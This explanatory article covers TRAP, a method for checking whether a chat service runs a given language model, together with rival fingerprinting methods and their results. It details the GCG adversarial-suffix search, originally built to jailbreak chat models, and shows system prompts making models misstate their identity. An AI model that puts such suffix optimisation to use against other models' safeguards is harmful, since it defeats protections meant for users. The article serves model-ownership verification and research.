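# TRAP: a test for which language model runs behind a chat service

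## The problem of identifying a hidden language model

TRAP (Targeted Random Adversarial Prompt) tests whether a chat service runs a particular language model. The tester asks the service for a random number and adds a short string of odd-looking text to the end of the request. If the service runs that model, it should reply with a number the tester chose beforehand, and otherwise with a different number.

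Martin Gubri, Dennis Ulmer, Hwaran Lee, Sangdoo Yun and Seong Joon Oh introduced the method in *TRAP* (2024). They released a first version in February 2024 and published the paper that August in the Findings volume of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing. They worked at the research lab Parameter Lab, at NAVER AI Lab and at partner universities. NAVER, a South Korean internet company, funded the work. Oh had been a research scientist at NAVER AI Lab before he became a professor at the University of Tübingen, with which NAVER (2021) had announced a partnership on trustworthy AI.

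The paper addresses two situations. In the first, a company releases a model openly under a licence that forbids certain uses, and a third party may build a product for one of those uses. In the second, an insider or intruder may leak a private model, which someone else then uses to run a service. In both cases, the owner suspects that the service runs their model but has little evidence beyond its replies in chat.

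### What a tester can and cannot see

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and a program that uses them to continue a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one and appends it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*). One of the simpler tests below relies on this fact.

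Temperature is a setting that controls how the program picks each token. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. Higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The deployer, the third party that runs the service, chooses the temperature and writes the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting chat services, therefore treats whatever answers the user as a model together with a configuration, which includes the system prompt and the sampling settings. The user sees only the output of the two combined, sometimes after it has passed through a safety filter.

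White-box access to a model means access to its internals, especially its weights. With the weights, a tester can compute the probability the model assigns to any token after any text. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds a grey-box level in between, where the service also returns token probabilities, as some commercial interfaces do. Black-box access gives the weakest evidence, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes to outputs being more random and less stable than a model's internals.

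Two rates measure how good an identification test is. The true positive rate is the share of tests on the right model that return "yes", and the false positive rate is the share of tests on other models that return "yes". A test that always returns "yes" has a perfect true positive rate but can't tell models apart, so either rate means little without the other. When the test is used to support an accusation of misuse, the false positive rate matters more, because each false positive implicates a deployer who has done nothing wrong.

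### Black-box identity verification

Gubri and colleagues named their problem black-box identity verification (BBIV). A tester has white-box access to a reference model and only black-box access to an unidentified model behind some service, and must decide whether the unidentified model is the reference model. Parameter Lab's public code page, *TRAP Source Code*, phrases the question as "Does this third-party application use our reference LLM?"

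The unequal access is realistic because an owner has the weights of its own model, and anyone can download the weights of an openly released one. TRAP needs the reference model's weights to compute its prompt. If the answer is "no", the tester still doesn't know which model the service runs, but BBIV doesn't require identifying it.

Detecting machine-written text is one of several problems that resemble BBIV but need different tools. Detectors classify a finished passage as written by a person or a machine. They do not identify which machine wrote it, and the person using the detector usually cannot choose what the passage is about. In BBIV, the tester already knows that a model is answering and can choose the question.

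Watermarking puts a hidden signal into a model or its output so that the owner can recognise it later. In their survey, Xu and colleagues describe a well-known scheme that uses the preceding token and a secret seed to split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at every step, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. An unusually high number of green tokens in a text then indicates that it came from the watermarked model. But the program that runs the model adds this watermark, so a thief who runs the stolen weights with a different program gets text without it. Other schemes train the signal into the weights, but Xu and colleagues note that it fades quickly under further training. Every watermark must also be in place before the model is released or leaked because, as Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM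 Ownership Verification*, nobody can add one to those copies afterwards. TRAP does not change the reference model, so an owner can start using TRAP after a leak.

Another task is to pick the hidden model from a fixed list. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tested a method for this on coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands. Their list had 24 models from eight families. When the true model was on the list, the method named it in 91 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the agent software. When they included unlisted models from the same families, which the method had to recognise as unlisted, balanced accuracy (which weights listed and unlisted models equally) was only about 80 per cent. A method without such a check always names a model from the list, even if the true model is not on it. BBIV tests for a single candidate,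 and it is an ordinary result for the hidden model not to match.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish four claims that such evidence might support: that a service uses some model family, that it uses one exact version, that a given endpoint (the address to which requests go) serves the model, and that the model handled one particular request. Proving one does not prove the others. BBIV concerns one exact version. Since a service can route different requests to different models, a match is strictly evidence only about the request that produced it. *AdaptPrint* assumes that the model stays the same during a short exchange, which is reasonable for most services, and anyone who pools several answers in a BBIV test must assume the same.

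Identifying a hidden model is most often confused with tracing derived models, which are made from the reference model by training it further or storing its weights at lower precision. Wu and colleagues want a test that detects every model derived from the reference model and rejects models with an independent origin. They contrast this with TRAP, whose prompts target one exact model. An owner worried about theft will often care more about detecting derived models, because a thief has good reason to alter a stolen model.

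### Is a quantized copy the same model?

Deployers often quantize a model to save memory and money, storing each weight in fewer bits, for instance 8 or 4 instead of 16. Almost every number in the file changes slightly. The model usually behaves much as before, though it may lose some quality. The definition of BBIV leaves unclear whether a test should give a positive result when a service runs a 4-bit copy of the reference model.

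Hu and colleagues would count the copy as a positive because they ask whether one model is derived from another, and lower precision does not change where the weights came from. Their experiments include 230 quantized models, and a good test should trace each one to its base model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, take the opposite view, that of a customer who pays for a certain model and wants exactly that model. They count a service's model as the same if its answers follow the same probability distribution as answers from the published weights, and quantization is one of the changes they aim to detect. Their test samples answers from both and checks statistically whether the two samples could come from the same distribution. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, it detected a median of 77.4 per cent of quantized and watermarked versions, but it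 was much less effective on 16-bit copies of 32-bit models. They then tested commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of 31 endpoints deviated from the weights Meta had released. Some were further from those weights than an entirely different model would have been, and a service can fail this badly even if it is honest about where its model came from.

The TRAP paper does not quite settle whether a quantized copy counts as the same model. Its problem statement requires an exact match, so by that standard it does not. But according to the abstract, detection survives "minor changes that do not significantly alter the original function", which would naturally include quantization. The paper's robustness tests vary only sampling settings and system prompts, neither of which changes the weights.

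It is cleaner to keep the strict definition, under which the reference model is one set of weights, the deployer's settings do not affect its identity, and a quantized copy is a derived model. If a quantized copy gives the chosen number, Hu and colleagues count a true positive, but under strict BBIV it is a false positive. Published rates for TRAP are therefore comparable only between papers that agree on what counts as the reference model. No black-box test can check the strict definition directly, because the tester must infer the weights from the answers, and two files that differ in a handful of bits will give the same answers to nearly every prompt.

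### Three simpler methods

Before turning to optimised prompts, Gubri and colleagues tried simpler ways to solve BBIV. The simplest was to ask several chat models questions such as "What is your name?" and "Who designed you?" With the default system prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat answered correctly. Two other models answered wrongly, although nobody had tried to mislead them. Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, gave its name as BlenderBot 3.0, a chatbot from Facebook's research lab, and denied any connection with Mistral. The open model OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be ChatGPT.

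A system prompt can make a model misstate its identity. The TRAP paper tested one that assigned a new name and maker and added that the assistant had never heard of OpenAI. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo said it was Claude, made by Anthropic, and explained what Anthropic is. Llama-2-70B-chat said it was ChatGPT under one such prompt and Claude under another. A chat model produces its name the way it produces any other text, from its training and its prompt. The deployer controls part of the prompt, so it can disguise the model with a sentence or two.

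A second idea relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. If each model has a favourite "random" number, that number might identify it. The TRAP paper tested this by asking for four random digits and collecting 10,000 completions per model. A truly random source would produce each of the 10,000 possible strings about once, but Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B all answered 1234. (The number in each name is the model's number of weights, in billions.) All three are chat models that outside groups built on Meta's original LLaMA, so this method failed to separate close relatives, which a test for an exact match must do.

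Parameter Lab's code repeats the request for a random number at temperatures from 0.1 to 2 and under nine system prompts, including ones for a tax adviser, a hiking guide and a writing assistant that speaks like Shakespeare. Llama-2-13B-chat's favourite number changed with the system prompt, so a tester who knew it under one prompt could miss the same model under another. TRAP keeps the request for a random number and adds a suffix, the odd-looking string, to push the reference model towards an answer it would not otherwise favour.

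The third method uses the tester's white-box access, and it is the only serious rival of the three. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of t tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4; at one twentieth, it is 20. A model tends to find its own writing unsurprising. So the tester sends the service an ordinary prompt, feeds the answer to the reference model, computes the perplexity and says "yes" if the result falls below a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer false accusations and misses more genuine cases.

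Gubri and colleagues ran this test with three reference models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The texts came from ten models: these three, their 13-billion-parameter versions, two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Each model answered 1,000 prompts for short stories on topics from Reddit, 1,000 biomedical research questions, and 1,000 prompts for Wikipedia-style introductions.

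On average, the reference model assigned lower perplexity to its own texts than to other models' texts. But the distributions overlapped heavily, most of all for Llama-2-7B-chat, and no threshold can separate the texts in the overlap. They overlap because low perplexity shows only that a text is predictable, and another model that writes plain, conventional prose will also produce predictable text.

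The TRAP paper plots true positive rates against false positive rates for both methods, with target answers of three, four and five digits. TRAP did better in every comparison but one. With three-digit answers and Vicuna-7B as the reference model, perplexity on the Wikipedia-style prompts did slightly better.

That exception is of limited use to a tester because the best style of prompt varied between models. Wikipedia-style prompts worked best for Vicuna-7B and worst for Llama-2-7B-chat, while biomedical questions worked best for Llama-2-7B-chat and worst for Guanaco-7B. A tester could find the right style for a given reference model by trying it out against other models beforehand, but this would take extra work, and the test would still need long answers from the service. Parameter Lab reports 150 output tokens for the perplexity test, compared with 3 to 18 for TRAP.

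## How TRAP builds its prompt

A TRAP prompt is an ordinary request for a random number followed by a 20-token suffix. Gubri and colleagues used the request "Write a random string composed of [N] digits", with N set to 3, 4 or 5, and added an instruction to reply with nothing else. The suffix looks like fragments of a code file. One that they computed for Llama-2-7B-chat, with 8152 as the target answer, begins "include eighht and betweenhungfur zam".

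The tester draws the target answer at random before computing the suffix, then places it in a longer target string. For 8152, the target string is "Sure, here is a random string of 4 digits: 8152". The tester searches for a suffix that makes the reference model likely to produce the whole string. The opening words come from the jailbreaking method that TRAP adapts, and they contradict the request for digits alone. This doesn't affect the test, because the tester looks only at the digits. An answer matches if its run of digits equals the target answer, with or without the opening words, and is invalid if it has no run of N digits.

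### Why the request asks for a random number

TRAP asks for a random string of N digits, a request with no correct answer. A question with a correct answer would be a poor basis for the test because, as Wu and colleagues point out, unrelated models share public knowledge and may answer natural questions identically. There are 10^N possible strings, so another model should produce the target with a probability near 10^−N, which is one in 1,000 for three digits and one in 10,000 for four.

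Language models choose randomly very badly, as Vicuna-7B's constant 1234 showed, but the estimate does not depend on their doing it well. Suppose another model answers t with probability q(t). If the tester draws the target uniformly from all 10^N strings, the probability of a match is

Σₜ 10^−N · q(t) = 10^−N · Σₜ q(t) ≤ 10^−N,

because the probabilities q(t) add up to at most 1. A model that always answers 1234 gives a match only if the tester happened to draw 1234, and a careful tester would discard that target.

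The calculation assumes that the other model's answer does not depend on the target. In TRAP it might, because the tester computes the suffix from the target and then sends the suffix to the service. If the other model can infer the target from the suffix, the probability of a false positive can be far above 10^−N.

A four-digit number has so many possible values that an unrelated model is very unlikely to give the target by luck, even on a single question. Wu and colleagues instead use multiple-choice questions with four options, where an unrelated model will often pick the target by luck, so they pool the answers to 20 questions.

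### The loss

The search needs a measure of how far the reference model is from producing the target string. TRAP uses

L(s) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | request, s, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Here s is the suffix, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target string in order, and the sum runs over all of these tokens. The term p is the probability that the reference model assigns to token yᵢ given the request, the suffix and the earlier target tokens.

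The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. A loss of 0 would mean the model is certain to produce the target string, and a loss of 0.7 means a probability of about one half. Unlike in the perplexity test, the scored text is fixed, and the tester varies what comes before it.

The search changes only the suffix. A later method by Hu and colleagues also puts an optimised suffix after a fixed request ("Randomly output a word from your vocabulary"). When they tried optimising the entire prompt instead, detection was weaker. Keeping the request fixed leaves fewer tokens to search over and makes the optimisation more stable.

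### Searching for the suffix

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^90 different suffixes of 20 tokens. To search them, TRAP uses greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed for jailbreaking, that is, for getting chat models to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Gubri and colleagues reused the code and most of the settings. Starting from an arbitrary suffix, the program repeats these steps:

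1. It computes a gradient at each of the 20 positions. For this it represents the token at a position as a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for the token that is there and 0 for all others, and differentiates the loss with respect to every entry. This gives a rough estimate of how the loss would change if any other token stood in that position.
2. At each position it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
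3. It draws 512 of these swaps at random, each changing a single token, and runs the reference model on all 512 resulting suffixes to get their exact losses.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and goes back to step 1.

Step 3 is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The gradient estimates are accurate enough to shortlist replacements but too crude to identify the best one.

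An older algorithm, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way as GCG but picks one position in advance and tries swaps only there. Zou and colleagues compared the two on a task much like TRAP's, in which a model had to output an exact string, averaging 16 tokens. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG succeeded on 88 per cent of the strings with Vicuna-7B and AutoPrompt on 25 per cent. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the figures were 57 and 3 per cent.

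Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps. Gubri and colleagues ran 1,500 because they found that more steps gave more reliable suffixes. The loss drops sharply at first and then declines slowly. It can rise at some steps, because GCG adopts the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix. The program therefore completes all 1,500 steps and returns the suffix with the lowest loss from any step. The average step at which the best suffix appeared ranged from 1,172 to 1,261, depending on the reference model and the number of digits.

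One suffix therefore requires 1,500 gradient computations and the scoring of 1,500 × 512 = 768,000 candidates. Parameter Lab used Nvidia V100 graphics cards and says a model with 7 billion parameters requires 32 GB of graphics memory. The tester does this computation once per suffix, and sending the finished prompt to a service costs no more than sending any other short message.

In *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid searching over tokens. They instead optimise the vector of numbers that represents a token inside the model, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. But no chat service accepts such vectors as input, so the owner has to build the vector into the model as a special token before releasing it. TRAP's search is slower but doesn't require changing the model.

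### Keeping the number out of the suffix

When Gubri and colleagues first applied GCG without changes, it produced suffixes that contained all or part of the answer. For a target of 314, a suffix might contain "314" itself, "thirty-one", the Roman numeral "XIV" or the French "quatorze". Such a suffix works on the reference model, but the hint may also lead other models to give the same answer.

They therefore barred certain tokens from the shortlist at every step. They compiled 445 words connected with numbers, starting with the digits and the number words in English, French, Spanish, Italian, German and Portuguese. The list also includes months and days of the week in all six languages, ordinals, prefixes such as "tri", shapes such as "triangle", runs of the letter x, and "octopus". With Roman numerals and the names of centuries added, this came to 432 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. They also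 allowed only tokens made of ASCII characters, which excluded accented letters and non-Latin scripts.

To measure the filter's effect, TRAP optimised 100 suffixes per reference model with the full filter, with only the digits barred, and with no filter. The table gives the false positive rates for four-digit targets.

| Tokens barred | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82% | 0.83% | 0.96% |
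| Digits only | 1.35% | 1.41% | 0.62% |
| Full filter | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For Llama-2-7B-chat, the full filter cut the false positive rate by a factor of about 29, to 0.13 per cent. That is still 13 times the 0.01 per cent expected by chance, so a little information about the target probably gets through the filter.

Barring only the digits helped little, and for Vicuna-7B it did worse than no filter. The search can still find suffixes that spell out the number in words or Roman numerals. For example, Gubri and colleagues report that a suffix optimised on Llama-2-7B-chat for the target 4713 contained "forty sevenones Those XIII digits", which includes forty-seven followed by thirteen. Guanaco-13B consistently produced 4713 when given this suffix, although it had not been optimised for that model. The full filter bars "forty", "seven" and "XIII". Since a single suffix can produce a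 match every time, the odd result for Vicuna-7B may come from only a few suffixes.

Even the full filter has gaps, because it bars whole tokens and the search can assemble a number word from fragments. The suffix for 8152 contains "eighht" and the suffix for 9275 contains "nineth", both of which point to the first digit. The suffix for 441 includes "kwietnia", Polish for "of April", the fourth month, and Polish is not among the six languages. Some of these may be coincidences. For example, "xiv" occurs in the suffix for 1499 and matches its first two digits, but it also occurs in the suffix for 1389. A hint at one digit of four is also much less useful to another model than a hint at the whole number.

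### Why the suffixes rarely work on other models

TRAP uses the same algorithm that Zou and colleagues used to produce suffixes that work on many models, but it needs suffixes that work on only one. Gubri and colleagues give four reasons why their suffixes seldom transfer to other models: TRAP requires an exact number, filters tokens, optimises on a single model, and runs for more steps.

The exact target probably matters most. A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any of the many replies that count as complying. Chat models also decide whether to refuse in similar ways, so what pushes one towards compliance may well push another. They have no shared tendency to answer a string of code fragments with the number 8152.

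In the ablation without a filter, other models gave Llama-2-7B-chat's target answers only 3.82 per cent of the time. The filter removes most of these false positives, but it cannot be the main reason the prompts rarely transfer to other models.

Optimising on only one model seems to help stop a prompt from working on others, but it is not enough by itself either. Zou and colleagues found that jailbreak suffixes optimised only on Vicuna-7B nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, whereas TRAP's suffixes for Vicuna-7B never drew the target answer from Vicuna-13B. The evidence that it helps comes from *SRAF* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which optimised prompts with the same kind of loss, but used 64 adjustable tokens and did not ask for numbers. Prompts optimised on Llama-2-7B alone had an average false positive rate of 0.3 per cent on unrelated models. Also optimising on a smaller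 model pruned from Llama 2 raised the rate to 3.0 per cent.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a related cause is TRAP's use of a single chat template, the fixed text that a chat program wraps around the user's message, to compute its loss. ProFLingo, a similar method from 2024, optimises over several templates at once, and they think this may be why it recognises more derived models than TRAP. The experiments in *SRAF* fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues optimised over several templates but still on one model, the prompts worked more often on derived models, but false positives on unrelated models rose from 0.3 to 1.1 per cent.

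The evidence is mixed on whether more optimisation steps make a prompt more specific to its target model. In a 500-step run by Zou and colleagues, success on other models rose during the first half and began to fall in the second, while the loss on the models used for optimisation kept falling. This looks like overfitting, and TRAP's 1,500 steps should produce more of it. But Wu and colleagues found that their most strongly optimised prompts could also push unrelated models towards the target, so they stop the search early. Their targets are single letters from A to D, and a strongly optimised prompt might push almost any model towards a letter. This seems less likely with TRAP's 10,000 possible answers, but Gubri and colleagues did not measure how false positives change with the number of steps.

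### Using more than one model

A tester who owns two models can look for a single suffix that works on both. Gubri and colleagues did this for Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B by adding the two models' losses. With four-digit targets, the joint suffixes produced the target answer in 84.8 per cent of attempts on Vicuna-7B and 81.8 per cent on Guanaco-7B, somewhat less often than suffixes made for one model. None of the eight other models in the test gave a target answer. A match from a joint suffix does not show which of the two models the service runs.

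The models must share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. The gradient at each position has one entry per vocabulary token, and the program can add two gradients only if each entry stands for the same token in both. Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B meet this condition because both derive from Meta's original LLaMA. Their common origin may also help joint optimisation succeed. When Wang and colleagues optimised prompts jointly on Llama-2-7B and an unrelated model, only 2 per cent succeeded on Llama-2-7B, against 78 per cent of prompts optimised on it alone. The owner of two independently trained models will probably need a separate suffix for each.

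Gubri and colleagues also proposed, but did not test, using additional models to make a suffix more specific. The loss would become contrastive, keeping the term that rewards the target answer from the reference model and adding one that rewards answers from one or more other models for being far from the target. Computing the new term would require access to those other models' probabilities, and there would be no guarantee about any model left out of the optimisation.

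Hu and colleagues try to make their prompts specific using the reference model alone. Each of their suffixes has to make the model prefer one randomly chosen token to another as the first token of its answer. Their loss includes the terms

−log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α · |z⁺ − z⁻|,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the scores that the model gives to the preferred and the other token, σ is a function that turns the difference into a value between 0 and 1, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards the right preference and the second penalises a large gap. The prompt therefore ends up close to the point where the preference would flip, and Hu and colleagues expect that point to lie elsewhere in an unrelated model. TRAP's loss has no such penalty, so the search keeps raising the probability of the target string as far as it can.

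## Detection rates on the original model and on altered ones

To measure how often the finished prompts work, Gubri and colleagues optimised 100 suffixes, each with its own random target, for each of three reference models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B) at each answer length from three to five digits. They sent each prompt ten times to its reference model and to each of nine other models, giving 1,000 answers per model. The nine were the two remaining reference models, the 13-billion-parameter versions of all three, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1. The snapshots of the two OpenAI models differ between the paper and Parameter Lab's code, but all date from 2023.

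| Reference model | Digits | True positive rate | Same, counting invalid answers as misses | Average false positive rate | Highest rate on one other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 0.83% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4 | 95.2% | 94.0% | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 5 | 76.8% | 75.1% | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| Guanaco-7B | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.0% |
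| Guanaco-7B | 5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.001% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.81% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 4 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 75.5% | 74.0% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a true positive rate of over 95 per cent and a false positive rate of under 0.2 per cent. Both figures come from Llama-2-7B-chat at four digits, which did worst of the three reference models at that length. The model gave the target in 940 of 987 valid answers, or 95.2 per cent. The other 13 answers contained no four-digit number, and counting them as misses lowers the rate to 94.0 per cent. The abstract claims its rates for a single interaction, so these answers should count as misses, although there is a case for leaving them out when a tester can ask again. The false positive rate in the results is 0.20 per cent, so the abstract's "under" is also slightly too favourable.

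Using four digits is a compromise. A fifth digit makes a chance match ten times less likely, but the reference model must also get one more digit right, and the true positive rate fell to about 75 per cent for two of the three models. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the average loss of the finished suffixes roughly doubled between four and five digits, from 0.069 to 0.140. However, loss does not reliably predict the true positive rate across models. Guanaco-7B's four-digit suffixes had an average loss of 0.155 and still produced the target every time, possibly because the loss also covers the opening words of the target string, which do not affect a match.

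### What the false positive rates average over

Gubri and colleagues report each false positive rate as the larger of the observed rate and the chance rate of 10^−N. The entries of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 per cent in the table are chance rates, and the observed average was zero in each case. With 1,000 answers per model, the experiment could not have measured a rate as low as one in 100,000.

The paper also gives the match rate for every pair of models, so readers can work out which models its averages include. For Llama-2-7B-chat's four-digit suffixes, Guanaco-7B gave the target in 1.0 per cent of tries and the four other open models never did. The average over these five is 0.20 per cent, which matches the published figure, so that figure leaves out the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Including them would lower the average to 0.12 per cent, close to the 0.13 per cent that the paper gives for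 the same suffixes in its comparison of token filters.

An average over several models is of limited use to a tester, because a suspected service usually runs only one. If that model is Guanaco-7B, the rate is 1.0 per cent, five times the headline figure. The gap is wider at three digits, where Vicuna-7B's suffixes made Guanaco-7B output the target in 4.0 per cent of tries but never made any other open model do so.

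The paper's main table appears to swap two false positive rates. It lists 0.81 per cent for Guanaco-7B and 0.10 per cent for Vicuna-7B, but in the pairwise results Guanaco-7B's suffixes never worked on another open model, and Vicuna-7B's worked 0.80 per cent of the time on average. The table above has the two figures in the corrected order.

Most of the false positives came from Guanaco-7B. No 13-billion-parameter version of a reference model ever gave the target of its 7-billion-parameter counterpart, even though the two share training data. Common ancestry explains only part of the pattern. Guanaco-7B and Vicuna-7B both derive from the original LLaMA, but Guanaco-7B's suffixes never worked on Vicuna-7B, and suffixes made for Llama 2 also worked on Guanaco-7B. Guanaco-7B may be easy to steer, which would fit its perfect scores on its own three- and four-digit suffixes.

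### A suffix tends to work always or never

The paper does not break its results down by suffix, but the totals suggest that each suffix gave the same result on all ten tries when Guanaco-7B or Vicuna-7B was the reference model. Ten matches in 1,000 answers, for example, probably came from one suffix that worked on Guanaco-7B every time rather than ten that each worked once. Every count of matches for these two reference models was a multiple of ten (1,000, 970, 960 and 740), as was Vicuna-7B's count of invalid answers at five digits (20). The rates for the joint suffixes, 84.8 and 81.8 per cent, also fit this pattern, since they equal 84 and 81 out of 99. Llama-2-7B-chat varied more between tries, with 991 matches at three digits and 751 at five.

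A single suffix therefore probably produced all of Guanaco-7B's four-digit matches. If so, the experiment amounts to about 100 independent trials per model, and the rates are less precise than 1,000 independent answers would give. One success in 100 trials gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent. For a model on which no suffix worked, the interval runs from zero to about 3.6 per cent.

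The same regularity makes it useful to screen suffixes in advance. The tester holds the reference model's weights, so they can try each suffix on it first and discard the ones that fail, which should bring the true positive rate under default settings close to 100 per cent. They can also try the suffixes on other open models and discard any that transfer. When testing the service, they will usually learn more by sending a second suffix than by sending the first one again.

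### Changed settings

All the rates so far come from models running with default settings, which a deployer can change. Gubri and colleagues tested such changes on Llama-2-7B-chat with four-digit targets. They measured only how the true positive rate changed, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

The default temperature in these experiments was 0.6. At temperatures below 1, which cover most practical use, the suffixes produced the target at least 81 per cent of the time. At higher temperatures the rate fell further, so a deployer could escape detection by raising the temperature, but the model would become much less useful. At a temperature of 2, Llama-2-7B-chat failed to produce any four-digit number in 35.2 per cent of its answers.

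Top-p is a second sampling setting. The program collects possible next tokens, most probable first, until their probabilities add up to p, then picks from those. Parameter Lab's code tries twenty values of p between 0.5 and 1, and the true positive rate never dropped below 90 per cent. This is unsurprising, because a low top-p discards improbable tokens, and a successful suffix has already made the target's digits highly probable.

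System prompts caused more trouble. Besides Llama 2's default, the researchers tried the eight other prompts from their tests of the plain request. Two are short and general, and six give the model a job, such as tax adviser or Xbox support agent. The suffixes worked fairly well with some of these prompts and failed with others. TRAP's lack of robustness to some system prompts is acknowledged in both the paper and Parameter Lab's code page.

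The failures probably have two causes. The search tunes a suffix to one exact context, and a different system prompt changes that context. Some system prompts also forbid the task. The tax adviser must turn away any question that is not about United States tax procedures, and the Xbox agent has a similar rule. A model that obeys such a rule will refuse to give a random number, whatever suffix follows the request.

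The weakness with system prompts matters more in practice than the one at high temperatures. Few deployers would run a product at a temperature of 2, but nearly all of them write their own system prompt, usually without intending to hide the model. The tester normally cannot see that prompt, and so cannot optimise the suffix for it.

### Further training and quantization

Gubri and colleagues did not test models with altered weights. Hu and colleagues did, in a comparison published at the ACL's annual meeting in July 2026. They were evaluating their own method, LLMPrint, which checks whether a model keeps the reference model's preferences within 300 pairs of words.

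They used two base models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, and collected widely downloaded variants from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For Llama-3-8B, they had 90 variants with further training and 24 quantized ones, which a good test should recognise. They also had 373 further-trained and 206 quantized variants of four other base models, which it should reject. They ran TRAP with three-digit answers, because this length had the best true positive rate in the original paper, and left all other settings at their defaults.

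| Base model | Alteration | TRAP, true positives | TRAP, false positives | LLMPrint, true positives | LLMPrint, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Further training | 0.596 | 0.500 | 0.944 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Quantization | 0.792 | 0.594 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Further training | 0.650 | 0.569 | 0.893 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Quantization | 0.703 | 0.633 | 0.984 | 0.012 |

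TRAP does only a little better than chance on these figures. It flagged at least half of the unrelated models, whereas the highest false positive rate for any pair of models in the original paper was 4.0 per cent. But Gubri and colleagues count answers, while Hu and colleagues count whole models. Their 0.650 for Mistral, for example, is 67 of 103 models. Classifying a whole model requires a rule for how many matches make it a positive, and Hu and colleagues do not state the rule they used for TRAP.

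A lax rule could produce such rates by itself. Suppose the tester sends 100 suffixes ten times each, as in the original experiment, and flags a model after a single match. An unrelated model has a probability of 0.001 of hitting a three-digit target by luck. Over 1,000 independent answers, the probability of at least one match is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

The rule would wrongly flag 63 per cent of models other than the reference model even if no suffix transferred. The measured rates are between 50 and 63 per cent, and they would fall below 63 if some models gave fewer valid answers or repeated themselves. This match suggests that Hu and colleagues used the rule, but does not show that they did. Another possible explanation is that TRAP's suffixes transfer more readily between the newer models that Hu and colleagues tested.

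Hu and colleagues blame TRAP's reliance on fixed strings, which they consider fragile when someone alters a model. Fragility would explain why TRAP misses derived models, but not why it flags unrelated ones. If the any-match rule is the right explanation, the true positive rates also overstate how well TRAP detects derived models, because it would still flag 63 per cent of them even if they no longer responded to the suffixes at all. The rates of 0.596 and 0.650 after further training would then mean that most of these variants responded hardly more than an unrelated model does.

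TRAP would have worked better with a stricter rule, at least on unaltered models. In the original experiment, the three-digit suffixes made for Llama-2-7B-chat produced 991 matches on that model and about 21 on the next-highest, so almost any threshold between those numbers separates them. Hu and colleagues gave LLMPrint such a threshold, which they set using 13 unrelated models. LLMPrint also needs far more data from the service, because it sends each of its 300 prompts 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries.

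### Results on a shared benchmark

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for tracing language models, includes a test that does not depend on a decision rule. Its benchmark, LeaFBench, contains 149 model instances built from seven base models of between 1.1 and 14 billion parameters. Some instances have altered weights, while others have the same weights but different system prompts or sampling settings. Pairing each instance with 13 possible source models gives 1,937 cases, and in each case the method must determine whether the instance derives from the source.

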